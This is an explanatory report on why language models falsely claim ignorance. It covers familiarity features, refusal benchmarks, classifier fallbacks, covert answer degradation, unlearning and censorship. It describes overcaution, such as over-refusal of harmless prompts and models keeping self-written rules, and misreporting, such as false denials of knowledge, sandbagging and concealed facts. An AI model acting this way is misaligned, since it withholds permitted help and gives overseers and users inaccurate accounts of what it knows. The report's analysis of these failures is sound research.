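The researchers next asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown names. It declined to answer some. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, it declined almost all, and when they removed the model's ability to use that feature, it declined far fewer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

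When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. They had not changed the facts stored in the model, so this is close to a deliberately induced false denial.

The features came from the base version of Gemma, which had been through pretraining but not post-training, and they also controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to refusal instead of creating a new signal. This is an efficient way to teach a model caution, but any errors in the familiarity signal carry over to the model's refusals.

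The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. To answer a question about a named person, later parts of the model use information that earlier parts have gathered at the end of the name. Strengthening the feature made the later parts draw less on the name, even when the name was famous. An unfamiliar-looking name could therefore make a model both more likely to decline and less able to retrieve the fact, so recall failure and mistaken abstention may share a cause.

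### An unfamiliar name for a familiar part

Both studies used the names of people, places and works, not anatomical terms, so applying their findings to anatomy is an inference. Suppose a model's training data often mentions the maxillary sinus, the air-filled space in the bone behind the cheek, but rarely uses its old name, the antrum of Highmore. A user asks what drains the antrum of Highmore. The model's weights encode the facts but link them mainly to the common name. If the old name does not activate the "known answer" features, the default stays on and the model replies that it has no information.

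The best support for the idea that a model can treat a familiar subject as unknown comes from a misspelled name. "Michael Joordan" activated the "unknown" feature, although the model knew plenty about Michael Jordan. A rare synonym for an anatomical term looks even less like the common name than a misspelling does, so it might have the same effect.

There are also reasons to doubt this explanation. In Haiku, the "unknown name" features respond partly to first names, which anatomical terms rarely contain. Strengthening those features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, so an unfamiliar name may not be enough to make a model decline. Large models have also probably read most of the old names many times, so the explanation is most plausible for small models and rare names. It would fit the report that LLaMA-70B did not recognise the caval hiatus, but that report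 provides too little evidence to confirm it.

If the inference is right, a model should falsely deny knowing about body parts with rare names and also make errors about obscure details of well-known organs. So much has been written about the heart that a question about one of its smallest veins could activate the "known answer" features and produce a confident guess, as the question about Karpathy did. A tester could check this by asking for the same fact under a common name and a rare one.

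### What training rewards

Haiku's pickleball answer is typical of a model that only continues text. Developers teach a chat model to decline to answer by including examples of this in post-training. According to the Gemma 2 technical report, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, data that encourages refusals improved the model's factual accuracy scores. In principle, such examples can also teach a model to deny knowledge it has, because whoever writes them has to judge what the model knows and may give "I don't know" as the reply to a question it could answer.

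*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how each stage of post-training affects a model's tendency to decline questions it should not answer directly. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 such questions, which rest on a false premise, leave out necessary details or have no known answer. The study tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after every stage. Training on example conversations, and then on preferences between replies, generally made the model more likely to decline. The main exception was questions with missing details, which it became less likely to decline. A final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, made it less likely to decline overall.

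Most benchmarks use scoring that favours guessing, and checkable rewards resemble that scoring. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer with made-up details.

The researchers' remedy is to state a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *p* is the probability that the model's answer is correct, its expected score for answering is

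*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right should decline, because answering would cost it an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point. A model that is 95% likely to be right should answer, because it would gain an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. Some examinations have used a similar penalty, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

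This scheme discourages needless caution as well as bluffing, since the second model gives up half a point whenever it declines. This partly addresses the worry that rewarding "I don't know" would produce more of it. But the model still has to estimate *p*, and if its estimate depends on how familiar a name looks, it will sometimes decline the wrong questions under any scoring rule.

Training examples of declining make a model more likely to say "I don't know", while most scoring makes it more likely to guess. False denials of knowledge should be more common where the examples have the stronger influence.

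### Claude 2.1 and the missing sandwich

The clearest documented case of a model declining to answer too often is from 2023, when Gregory Kamradt tested Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which could read about 500 pages at once. He hid a sentence in a long collection of essays about start-ups by the investor Paul Graham. According to the sentence, the best thing to do in San Francisco on a sunny day was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. When Kamradt asked for the most fun thing to do in the city, Claude often replied that the essay gave no definitive answer.

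Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, published that December, reports that Claude's score on the test rose from 27% to 98% when the company added one line to the start of Claude's reply: "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". The line contains nothing about San Francisco or sandwiches, so Claude must have been able to find the sentence in most of the cases where it had said the text held no answer.

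The line probably worked because of its position, since the natural continuation after it is a sentence from the document rather than an apology. The opening words of an answer seemed to have a similar effect in the car wash tests, where Claude usually answered correctly once it had written that the car had to reach the car wash.

Anthropic blamed the denials on training. It had taught Claude 2.1 to make fewer unsupported claims, partly by teaching it not to answer from a document that lacked enough information. With this training, Claude 2.1 gave 30% fewer incorrect answers than Claude 2.0 and was three to four times less likely to claim wrongly that a document supported a statement. But Anthropic believed this training had also made the model reluctant to rely on a sentence that looked out of place. In its own version of the test, the company put a line declaring a "National Needle Hunting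 Day" into an American spending bill. Claude noticed the line but was reluctant to treat the holiday as real.

Claude had much less trouble with sentences that belonged in the text. Graham mentions in one essay that he took a snapshot of his company's website a few hours before Yahoo announced it was buying the company. Claude correctly answered a question about this wherever the essay appeared in the collection.

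Some of this caution was reasonable, since a stray sentence about sandwiches in an essay on start-ups might well be a mistake or a trick. Claude's reply was still false, because it could have reported the sentence and added that it looked out of place.

The case supports the idea that training against errors can cause false denials, but does not prove it. Anthropic presented its explanation as a belief and did not compare Claude 2.1 with an otherwise identical model without that training. The model was also reading a document rather than recalling a fact from its weights, so the case is only an analogy for a chatbot that denies knowing anatomy.

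A smaller piece of evidence does concern stored facts. Ferrando and colleagues found that Gemma 2B IT, another small chat model from Google, declined almost every question about basketball players. Some of these refusals were probably false denials, because the list included players famous enough for a similar model to have stored facts about them. The researchers left players out of that part of their study instead of making the model answer, so the number of false denials is unknown.

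### The Refusal Index

Counting refusals does not show whether a model declines the right questions. Telling a chatbot to be careful will raise the count even if it declines questions at random. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that avoids this problem, the Refusal Index, which is the rank correlation between the probability that a model declines a question and the probability that it would get the question wrong.

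A rank correlation measures how well two rankings of the questions agree, one by how likely the model is to decline each question and the other by how likely it is to answer it wrongly. The index is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A model that declines often and one that rarely declines can have the same index, because only the order matters.

Pan and colleagues use two passes instead of measuring these probabilities directly, which would require asking every question many times. In the first pass, the model may answer or decline. In the second, they repeat only the questions it declined and instruct it to answer. They then know for each question whether the model declined it and whether its answer was wrong.

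To estimate the correlation from these results, they assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for how strongly the model tends to decline it and one for how likely the model is to get it wrong, and that the two scores together follow a bell-shaped distribution with correlation *ρ*. The model declines when the first score passes a certain level, and errs when the second does. They then find the value of *ρ* that best fits the counts and calculate the index as (6/π) × arcsin(*ρ*/2).

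If a model declines half of a set of questions and would get half of the whole set wrong, the index is *ρ* = sin(2π(*q* − 1/4)), where *q* is the share of all questions that it both declines and gets wrong. Suppose that a chatbot declines 50 of 100 anatomy questions, and that 50 of its 100 eventual answers are wrong. The table uses these invented numbers to show how the index changes with the number of wrong answers that are to declined questions.

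| Wrong answers among the 50 questions it declined | Wrong answers among the 50 it chose to answer | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.30 |
| 35 | 15 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 |

In the fourth row, the chatbot could answer ten of the questions it declined, so a chatbot with an index of 0.80 can still make many false denials.

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on five sets of questions. One set contained difficult factual questions, and another contained questions generated from Wikipedia. The other three tested how models respond to text that contains false, conflicting or insufficient information.

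On the Wikipedia questions, five open models had an average index of 0.48, ranging from 0.36 for Gemma 3 12B to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 72B. The average fell to 0.24 when the accompanying text contradicted itself and to 0.32 when it did not contain the answer. In the invented example above, an index of 0.48 would mean that the chatbot could answer about 17 of the 50 questions it declined. This is only a rough guide to the scale, because the real models declined and erred at different rates from that chatbot.

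More accurate models were not reliably better at choosing what to decline. Accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in the index between models, and size was not a strong predictor either. The developer mattered more. The two Claude models scored highest, and most Qwen models also did better than expected from their accuracy, while all the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models did worse. The researchers conclude that training methods matter more than scale, which fits the evidence that post-training connects the familiarity signal to refusals. But they could not see the companies' training data, so they can only guess at the cause.

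Prompts that encouraged caution made models decline more often but did little to help them choose which questions to decline. Across four such prompts, the refusal rates of five models varied about four times as much, relative to their averages, as the index of how well they chose. A user who tells a chatbot to admit when it doesn't know may therefore get fewer wrong answers, but the chatbot may also claim more often not to know things it does know.

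The index's ranking of the models changed a good deal between test settings, with an agreement score of 0.47 on a scale where random rankings score 0.25 and identical ones score 1. This casts some doubt on the researchers' claim that the index measures a stable ability. A correct answer on the second pass can also be a lucky guess, which would matter more for the number of bones in the wrist than for a person's name. Still, the index agreed closely with the results when the researchers asked each question 100 times.

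### Reasoning models

Reasoning helps a model recall facts, but training a model to reason seems to make it less likely to decline questions that have no proper answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, a version of DeepSeek R1 and s1.1, with the ordinary chat models they were built on, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. The reasoning models declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average. They did worse even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made them more accurate.

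One kind of question gives a dose of medicine per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. A good reply asks for the weight. The reasoning models often made up the missing detail. They expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers. Giving s1.1 more time to reason made its answers more accurate but did not make it better at declining to answer, and on one set of mathematics problems made it worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

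The models in the study almost never recognised the unanswerable questions in MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger versions of Llama were hardly better at declining to answer than the smallest. Instructions describing when not to answer helped both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in needless refusals.

The result most relevant to false denials, which the researchers mention only briefly, is that when the models declined to answer, they were usually right to. Their main failure on this benchmark was declining too rarely. But the benchmark mostly tests whether a model can tell if anyone could answer a question, while a false denial concerns a question that the model itself could answer. A model could be good at noticing that a question leaves out a necessary weight and still wrongly claim not to know a muscle.

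The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the comparison of reasoning models covers only two pairs. Newer models also seem to rarely decline to answer when they lack an answer, judging by tests by Mayer and colleagues and by Calderon and colleagues. But neither study compared the same model before and after reasoning training, so it is unclear whether the 24% figure holds for current systems.

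Reasoning training probably makes false denials less common, since it improves recall and reduces the tendency to decline. But it also leads to more confident answers when the model should ask for more information or say "I don't know". If a user asks which rib is likely to be broken and gives no symptoms, a reasoning model may be more likely than an ordinary one to name a rib.

### Whether "I don't know" describes the model's state

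If a model's "I don't know" is a report on its own state, it should depend on whether the model has the fact, and to some extent it does. Features in Haiku and Gemma differ between familiar and unfamiliar names, and changing those features changes the replies. All the Refusal Index averages that Pan and colleagues reported were above zero, so models tend to decline questions they would get wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites 2022 work in which larger models were fairly good at estimating their own accuracy on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

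Ferrando and colleagues found another signal in Gemma 2B IT. One feature was active on text about things that nobody has disclosed or discovered, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. Its activation also tended to differ between questions the model was about to get right and those it was about to get wrong. It distinguished the two with a score of 73, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The researchers had kept only questions that the model answered, so it gave wrong answers despite this internal sign of error. Similarly, other models have ranked a correct answer highest internally without ever writing it.

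Asking a model directly what it knows works poorly. The same team asked Gemma 2 "Are you sure you know", followed by the name of a player, film, city or song, and requested a yes or no. The smaller model tended to answer yes even for unfamiliar names. Strengthening the "known" or "unknown" feature moved the answer in the expected direction, but only slightly, even though the "unknown" feature almost completely controlled whether the model declined a question. A model's answers about its own knowledge are therefore only loosely connected to the mechanism that makes it decline.

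The reasons models give for declining to answer are even less reliable. The researchers detected refusals using stock phrases, including an apology for lacking access to real-time information. A model does not need real-time information to say when a retired basketball player was born. It has probably learned the phrase from examples of refusals and produces it whenever it declines.

Statements of confidence have similar problems. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked several open models to answer trivia questions and state their confidence. They counted an error as a "delusion" if the model's confidence was higher than its average for correct answers. By this standard, about 78% of Qwen2.5 7B's errors were delusions, compared with 28–30% for the 72-billion-weight version. The 78% figure overstates the problem, because a model that gives almost every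 answer near-certain confidence will have most of its answers, right or wrong, just above the average. But its stated confidence is then nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

When Xu and colleagues told the models to decline questions they did not know, the models were less likely to decline questions that had led to these high-confidence errors than questions that had led to other errors. Training the models to reject their wrong answers also worked less well for the high-confidence errors, and the models tended to repeat these errors when asked to reconsider.

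These results concern wrong answers, so they mainly show that a confident reply is poor evidence of knowledge. They are weaker evidence about whether a model is right when it claims ignorance. The Refusal Index addresses that more directly, and its middling scores suggest that such claims are informative but often wrong. A claim of ignorance is more credible when the question uses a well-known name, because familiar names normally make a model more likely to answer. When the name is rare, the model may not have recognised it. Asking about the same structure by its common name might settle the matter, whereas asking "Are you sure you don't know?" will not.

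## Refusals and denials that come from rules

A company can enforce a content rule by using a separate program to screen questions or by training the model itself to decline certain subjects. Whether users can recognise a refusal depends on whether the company discloses the rule and on what they see instead of an answer.

### Claude Fable 5 and the question about protein

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. The next day a journalist asked it "What is protein?" According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, the question triggered a switch to a weaker model. Questions about mitochondria, cell membranes and hay fever reportedly triggered the same switch, although Fable 5 answered "what is DNA".

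Missing knowledge cannot explain the switch. Fable 5 answered the protein question normally within days, and Anthropic is unlikely to have taught it the definition in between. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

Anthropic's safety classifiers triggered the switch. When one of them detects a restricted biology task or a harmful output, the system sends the request to a less capable fallback model. The fallback was Opus 4.8 at launch, and Opus 5 later replaced it for biology. A student who asked about protein therefore lost very little, since Opus could define it too.

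Anthropic explains the classifier with a diagram that arranges biology questions along a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Next to the harmful end are "dual-use" questions, whose answers could help develop a new medicine or a weapon. The classifier blocks everything past a boundary that Anthropic deliberately set on the harmless side of the dual-use questions. The questions between this boundary and the dual-use ones form a safety margin, and they are blocked even though they are very likely harmless. At launch, the margin covered almost all of biology.

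Even an accurate classifier can block mostly harmless questions if harmful ones are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every million biology questions come from someone planning harm, and that a classifier catches 99% of these but also flags 2% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful questions and 19,998 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its blocks would be mistakes. Any filter that looks for something rare has this problem. Making the classifier less strict would block fewer harmless questions but let more harmful ones through, unless it also got better at telling them apart.

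Anthropic gave two reasons for accepting so many mistakes. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. A more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer, and the company preferred to release the model to everyone else in the meantime. It also pointed out that the purpose of a biology question is often hard to judge. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

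These reasons are persuasive for virology and toxicology, but they do not show that a question about protein is dangerous, and Anthropic did not claim that they did. It accepted such blocks as a drawback of releasing early.

### What users complained about

The immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that ordinary cancer terminology set off the safeguards, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions would involve a fallback. But that figure is an average over all users, many of whom never ask about biology, so someone who asked almost only about biology could have met a fallback in nearly every session.

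*'Access versus catastrophe'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), even Andrej Karpathy, who had announced the month before that he was joining Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

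Users also had trouble working out what had triggered a block. Some suspected that the system was judging their earlier conversations as well as their current question. Anthropic's later help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, partly confirms this, saying that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier chats, uploaded files and search results. If a student uploads a virology paper and then asks where the larynx is, the paper could trigger a block, and the student might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the chatbot has a rule about the larynx.

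### How the filters stand now

In August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training examples from those rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic said that people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or biology coursework should see far fewer of them. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted.

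The 85% figure is a count of blocks, so it does not show what share of harmless questions still fail or what share of harmful ones now succeed. On the harmful ones, Anthropic said only that it had checked the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists safeguards among the customer complaints that the next version, Fable 5.1, was meant to address. Fable 5.2 followed in November and had about 40% fewer biology blocks than 5.1 in the company's early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If Fable 5.1 blocked as often as Fable 5 did after the August update, every 100 biology blocks before that update would have fallen to 15 after it and to nine with Fable 5.2. This is a rough estimate, because the two percentages come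 from different tests and nobody outside the company seems to have checked either.

Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Opus 5. Anthropic does not name anatomy among the restricted subjects, so a question about the caval hiatus should now rarely trigger the filter. By September, the company said biology was among the areas where its classifiers raised the fewest false alarms. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that the classifier blocks before any answer appears, so a user can pay for a mistaken block. The company says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

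Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2, which vetted life scientists can apply to use, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards. Because the two have the same stored knowledge, only the safeguards can explain a case where Mythos answers a question and Fable does not.

### Answers weakened without notice

Fable 5 also launched with a hidden safeguard for requests about building advanced AI systems, such as setting up the infrastructure to train a large language model. Users still got an answer, but the system had deliberately made it worse. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety, and described the intervention as "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

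Researchers found the paragraph within hours. According to Understanding AI, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called a model "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less intelligent without notifying him. Other critics feared that academics could no longer test the model fairly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

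Anthropic apologised on 10 June and said these requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as biology requests already did. The safeguard had been running since launch, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), so some users had probably received weakened answers.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) also quotes the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust, because people can probe it to find its limits, and that this takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, so the company said it could release one quickly with very few false positives. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusal altogether.

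The argument about probing has some merit, since each notice gives a persistent attacker a clue to where the boundary lies. The claim about false positives is harder to accept, because hiding a safeguard also hides its mistakes. Unutmaz could complain about the cancer terms because he could see that something had blocked them. A researcher who received a poor answer about training a model had no reason to report it as a safeguard's mistake.

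A weakened answer looks like a knowledge gap to the user. If a company applied the same technique to sexual anatomy, a chatbot might give a vague reply or name the wrong nerve each time a student asked which nerve carries sensation from the genitals, much as it would if it had never learned about the pudendal nerve. There is no evidence that any company treats anatomy this way, but the Fable 5 case shows that a large developer was willing to do it for another subject. Models can also deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and this can look like ignorance too.

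Users remained suspicious after the safeguard ended. In November they complained that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects, and Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that the company had not trained it to sabotage work. He attributed part of the trouble to excessive caution, because Claude may write extra rules for itself during a long task and keep following them after they stop being useful. Infobae reports that Anthropic had found this in both Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 and suggested asking Claude to review its rules and delete the ones it no longer needed. If Arbus is right, a chatbot can refuse because of a rule it wrote for itself, but users who remembered June had little way to check his explanation.

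While training Fable 5.2, Anthropic held back the model's progress in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Help Net Security reports that the model performs about as well as Opus 5.5 in those areas. Because the model is actually weaker at these skills, no classifier has to block anything and no notice appears, so a user would have to read about the limit elsewhere.

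### Harmless questions that a model refuses by itself

A chatbot with no classifier in front of it can still refuse a harmless question, because a model can generalize too broadly from the examples used to train it to decline dangerous ones. It may learn to react to a question's wording rather than its purpose. For example, a student in a dissection class might ask where to cut to expose the carotid artery, the large artery in the neck. The question is ordinary in that setting, but much of its wording could also appear in a question about killing someone.

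The best-known test of over-refusal is XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023. It has 250 harmless prompts of ten kinds, many of which use an alarming word innocently, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Another 200 prompts are similar in form but unsafe. These are needed to expose a model that answers everything, since such a model would never over-refuse. The paired car wash questions are based on the same principle.

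Meta's Llama 2, tested with the instructions that Meta originally supplied, refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright and partly refused another 22%. Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. The model refused less often without Meta's instructions, so training alone did not cause all of the refusals.

OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues released in 2024, is much larger, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including violence and sexual content. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, and used other models to remove any that remained unsafe. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. Evidently, a developer could make a model of that period safer by making it refuse more requests of every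 kind, which is easier than teaching it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Neither benchmark gives a refusal rate that applies to ordinary anatomy questions, because both use prompts chosen as likely to trigger refusals. OR-Bench also has a harder subset of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had already refused. The results above are for models from 2023 and 2024. They are good evidence that over-refusal exists and that innocent wording can cause it, but weak evidence of how often a chatbot released in 2026 will refuse a medical student's question.

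Tests of this kind can also miss false denials. A program that counts refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will not count "I have no information about that muscle". A person reading that reply could not be sure whether to count it.

### Sexual and reproductive anatomy

Over-refusal seems most likely with questions about sexual anatomy. Words such as "vulva" and "penis" appear in both textbooks and pornography, so a model that has learned to treat them as a warning sign will sometimes refuse a textbook question. Refusing these questions could also do more harm than refusing a question about the wrist. Some people ask a chatbot about their genitals because they are too embarrassed to ask anyone else, and a refusal may make them think the question was indecent.

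There is little direct evidence. According to Constantin, one observer joked in August that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". The joke is not a test result, and it does not show which rule was involved. Opus would normally have answered the question if the biology classifier had blocked it, but there might have been no answer at all if the model had refused because the subject was sexual.

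In a 2025 study, Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University compared how four chatbots handled sexual conversations and role-play. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused consistently, while GPT-4o tended to redirect the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with milder requests but refused more explicit ones. DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent, and sometimes stated a refusal and then provided the content. These differences make it plausible that chatbots also differ in how they treat sexual anatomy, though a model could refuse every request for erotic role-play and still answer every question about the parts of the vulva.

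A proper study would ask the same questions about different parts of the body. It might ask for the blood supply, nerve supply and main parts of both the elbow and the vulva, then compare how often each chatbot declined to answer. It would also have to allow for real differences in knowledge, because medical texts have historically described the clitoris in less detail than the penis. A chatbot that describes the clitoris poorly may be repeating a gap in its sources.

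### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge from a trained model, such as private details about a person, the text of a copyrighted book or steps towards building a weapon. Retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted text would be very expensive, so researchers try to change the finished model instead, which they call unlearning.

*Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides the existing methods into two groups. Methods in one group leave the model's weights unchanged. A detector scores how likely each question is to concern the forbidden subject, and if the score passes a threshold, the system changes the question before the model receives it. The model stays fluent and keeps its other abilities, but it also keeps the forbidden knowledge, which may come out when someone words a question in a way the detector misses.

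Other methods change the model's weights. The simplest reverses ordinary training, adjusting the model so that the unwanted answer becomes less probable. This acts on particular words, but the model may have stored the fact in a form that supports many wordings. It also doesn't control which answer becomes more probable instead.

An invented example shows the difficulty. Before choosing its next word, a model gives each candidate a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Yang and colleagues combine the scores into a single number that they call energy, borrowing the term from physics. In its simplest form it is

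*E* = −log(*e*^*z*₁ + *e*^*z*₂ + … )

where *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the scores of the candidates. They treat low energy as a sign that the model has a confident answer and high energy as a sign that it has none. Suppose that a developer wants a model to forget the level of the caval hiatus, and that there are only three candidates.

| | Score for T8 | Score for T10 | Score for T12 | Probability of the top answer | Energy |
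|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 6 | 2 | 1 | 98% (T8) | −6.0 |
| After suppressing "T8" | 0 | 6 | 1 | 99% (T10) | −6.0 |
| After removing any preference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% each | −2.1 |

In the second row, the model no longer gives T8 as its answer, so a test that checked only for the right answer would count the unlearning as a success. But the model is now just as confident in a wrong answer, and its energy has hardly changed. In the third row, the model favors no answer, which is closer to real ignorance. Yang and colleagues therefore train the model to raise its energy on the forbidden subject, and have it refuse whenever the energy passes a limit. They report average gains over earlier methods of about 25% for Llama models and 33% for Qwen models on three standard tests.

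But energy is an imperfect measure of knowledge, because adding the same amount to every score changes the energy without changing the probabilities. If all three scores in the last row were 6 instead of 1, the model would still give all three options equal probability, yet its energy would be about −7.1, lower than in the example where it had the knowledge. Improving on earlier methods also doesn't prove that nothing remains.

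Another approach is to train the model to claim ignorance. Pratyush Maini and colleagues included it in TOFU, their 2024 test of unlearning. They invented 200 authors, taught a model facts about them, and tried several ways of making it forget some of them. One was to train it to answer questions about those authors with variations on "I don't know". Because the authors were fictional, the researchers could compare the result with a model that had never learned about them. This comparison is impossible for a real subject such as the heart.

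If the facts survive this training, each "I don't know" is a false denial that the developer intended. Studies of other unlearning methods suggest that facts often survive. In 2023, Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tried to recover facts that an editing method had supposedly deleted from a model's weights, and succeeded up to 38% of the time. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest. The facts could not be guessed from one another, so if the models had truly lost them, retraining on some should not have brought back the others. Instead, the models regained 88% of their earlier accuracy.

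This is strong evidence that the tested methods mostly hid knowledge without removing it. Removal may still be possible, and newer methods may do better. Researchers need access to a model's weights to run such a test. Someone using a chatbot through a website would get the same "I don't know" whether the fact was gone or only hidden.

Developers have no obvious reason to remove basic anatomy from a model. They are more likely to damage that knowledge by accident while removing something related. Models do not store facts separately, so trying to remove dangerous virology could also weaken a model's knowledge of the lungs. The model would then lack that knowledge, even though a rule had caused the gap.

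### Political subjects

Political censorship gives a better idea of what deliberate denial looks like in models that the public uses. In a 2026 study, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere more than a hundred questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate.

These results alone do not show that the Chinese models were withholding facts. Censorship of the Chinese internet also affects the text that developers train on, so a model might never have learned some of the facts. Helena Casademunt and colleagues examined this possibility in another 2026 study, using Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models often gave false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, but sometimes answered the same kind of question correctly.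 A model cannot do that reliably unless it has stored the facts, so at least some of the false answers concealed knowledge.

The evidence concerns falsehoods and refusals more than chatbots saying "I don't know", and there is no comparable evidence for anatomy. It is still relevant because an occasional correct answer can reveal a suppressed fact. If a chatbot usually denies knowing anything about the clitoris but once describes its structure accurately, it has almost certainly stored some information about it.

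### What the user can observe

A fallback to another model is the easiest case to recognise. Anthropic's own apps show a notice that the model has changed and label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. Users can tell from the notice that a classifier intervened, but the cause may be a file or an earlier message rather than the latest question.

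Users may not see the notice in products that other companies build on the same model. Automatic switching is off by default for these companies. Unless they set it up, Anthropic returns a code that gives the reason the model stopped, and the companies choose what their software displays. A careless developer of an anatomy app might show "Sorry, no information is available" for every failed request, so the user would read a false denial that the model didn't write.

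A phrase about policy, such as "I can't discuss sexual content", points to a rule but is less reliable than a notice, because the model writes the phrase itself and the reason it gives may not be the real one. The phrase also doesn't show that the model could have answered, since a chatbot that refuses all questions about the pelvis will refuse even those it has no answer to.

Users can learn least from a plain "I don't know." It may be true, or the model may be declining by default, as researchers found Claude 3.5 Haiku does. A developer may also have trained the model to give that reply. If the model has been secretly weakened, the user may get a worse answer than it should give instead of "I don't know." If another product answers the same question well, a rule becomes a more likely explanation, but that product may use a model that knows more.

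## How to test whether the ignorance is real

When a chatbot says "I don't know," the user can keep asking in other ways. In July 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen gave people experimenting with GPT-3 a rule for interpreting their results: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means asking the model questions and collecting its answers. *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a MetaFilter discussion thread, quotes his message. He added that when GPT-3 failed him, he nearly always eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

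A tester can refute a chatbot's claim that it doesn't know about the caval hiatus, but can never fully confirm it. If the chatbot reliably places the hiatus at vertebral level T8 with web search turned off, it has stored the fact. If it keeps failing, a gap in its knowledge becomes more likely, but a question nobody has tried might still get the right answer.

### What a run of failures proves

Repeated failures limit how often the model could be answering correctly. If it has probability *p* of answering correctly on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that all *n* tries fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is at least 5% only if *p* is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which statisticians call the 95% upper bound.

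| Tries, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After 20 failures, the model might still answer correctly up to about one time in seven. This bound applies only to the wording and settings tested, so each new wording needs its own run of tries.

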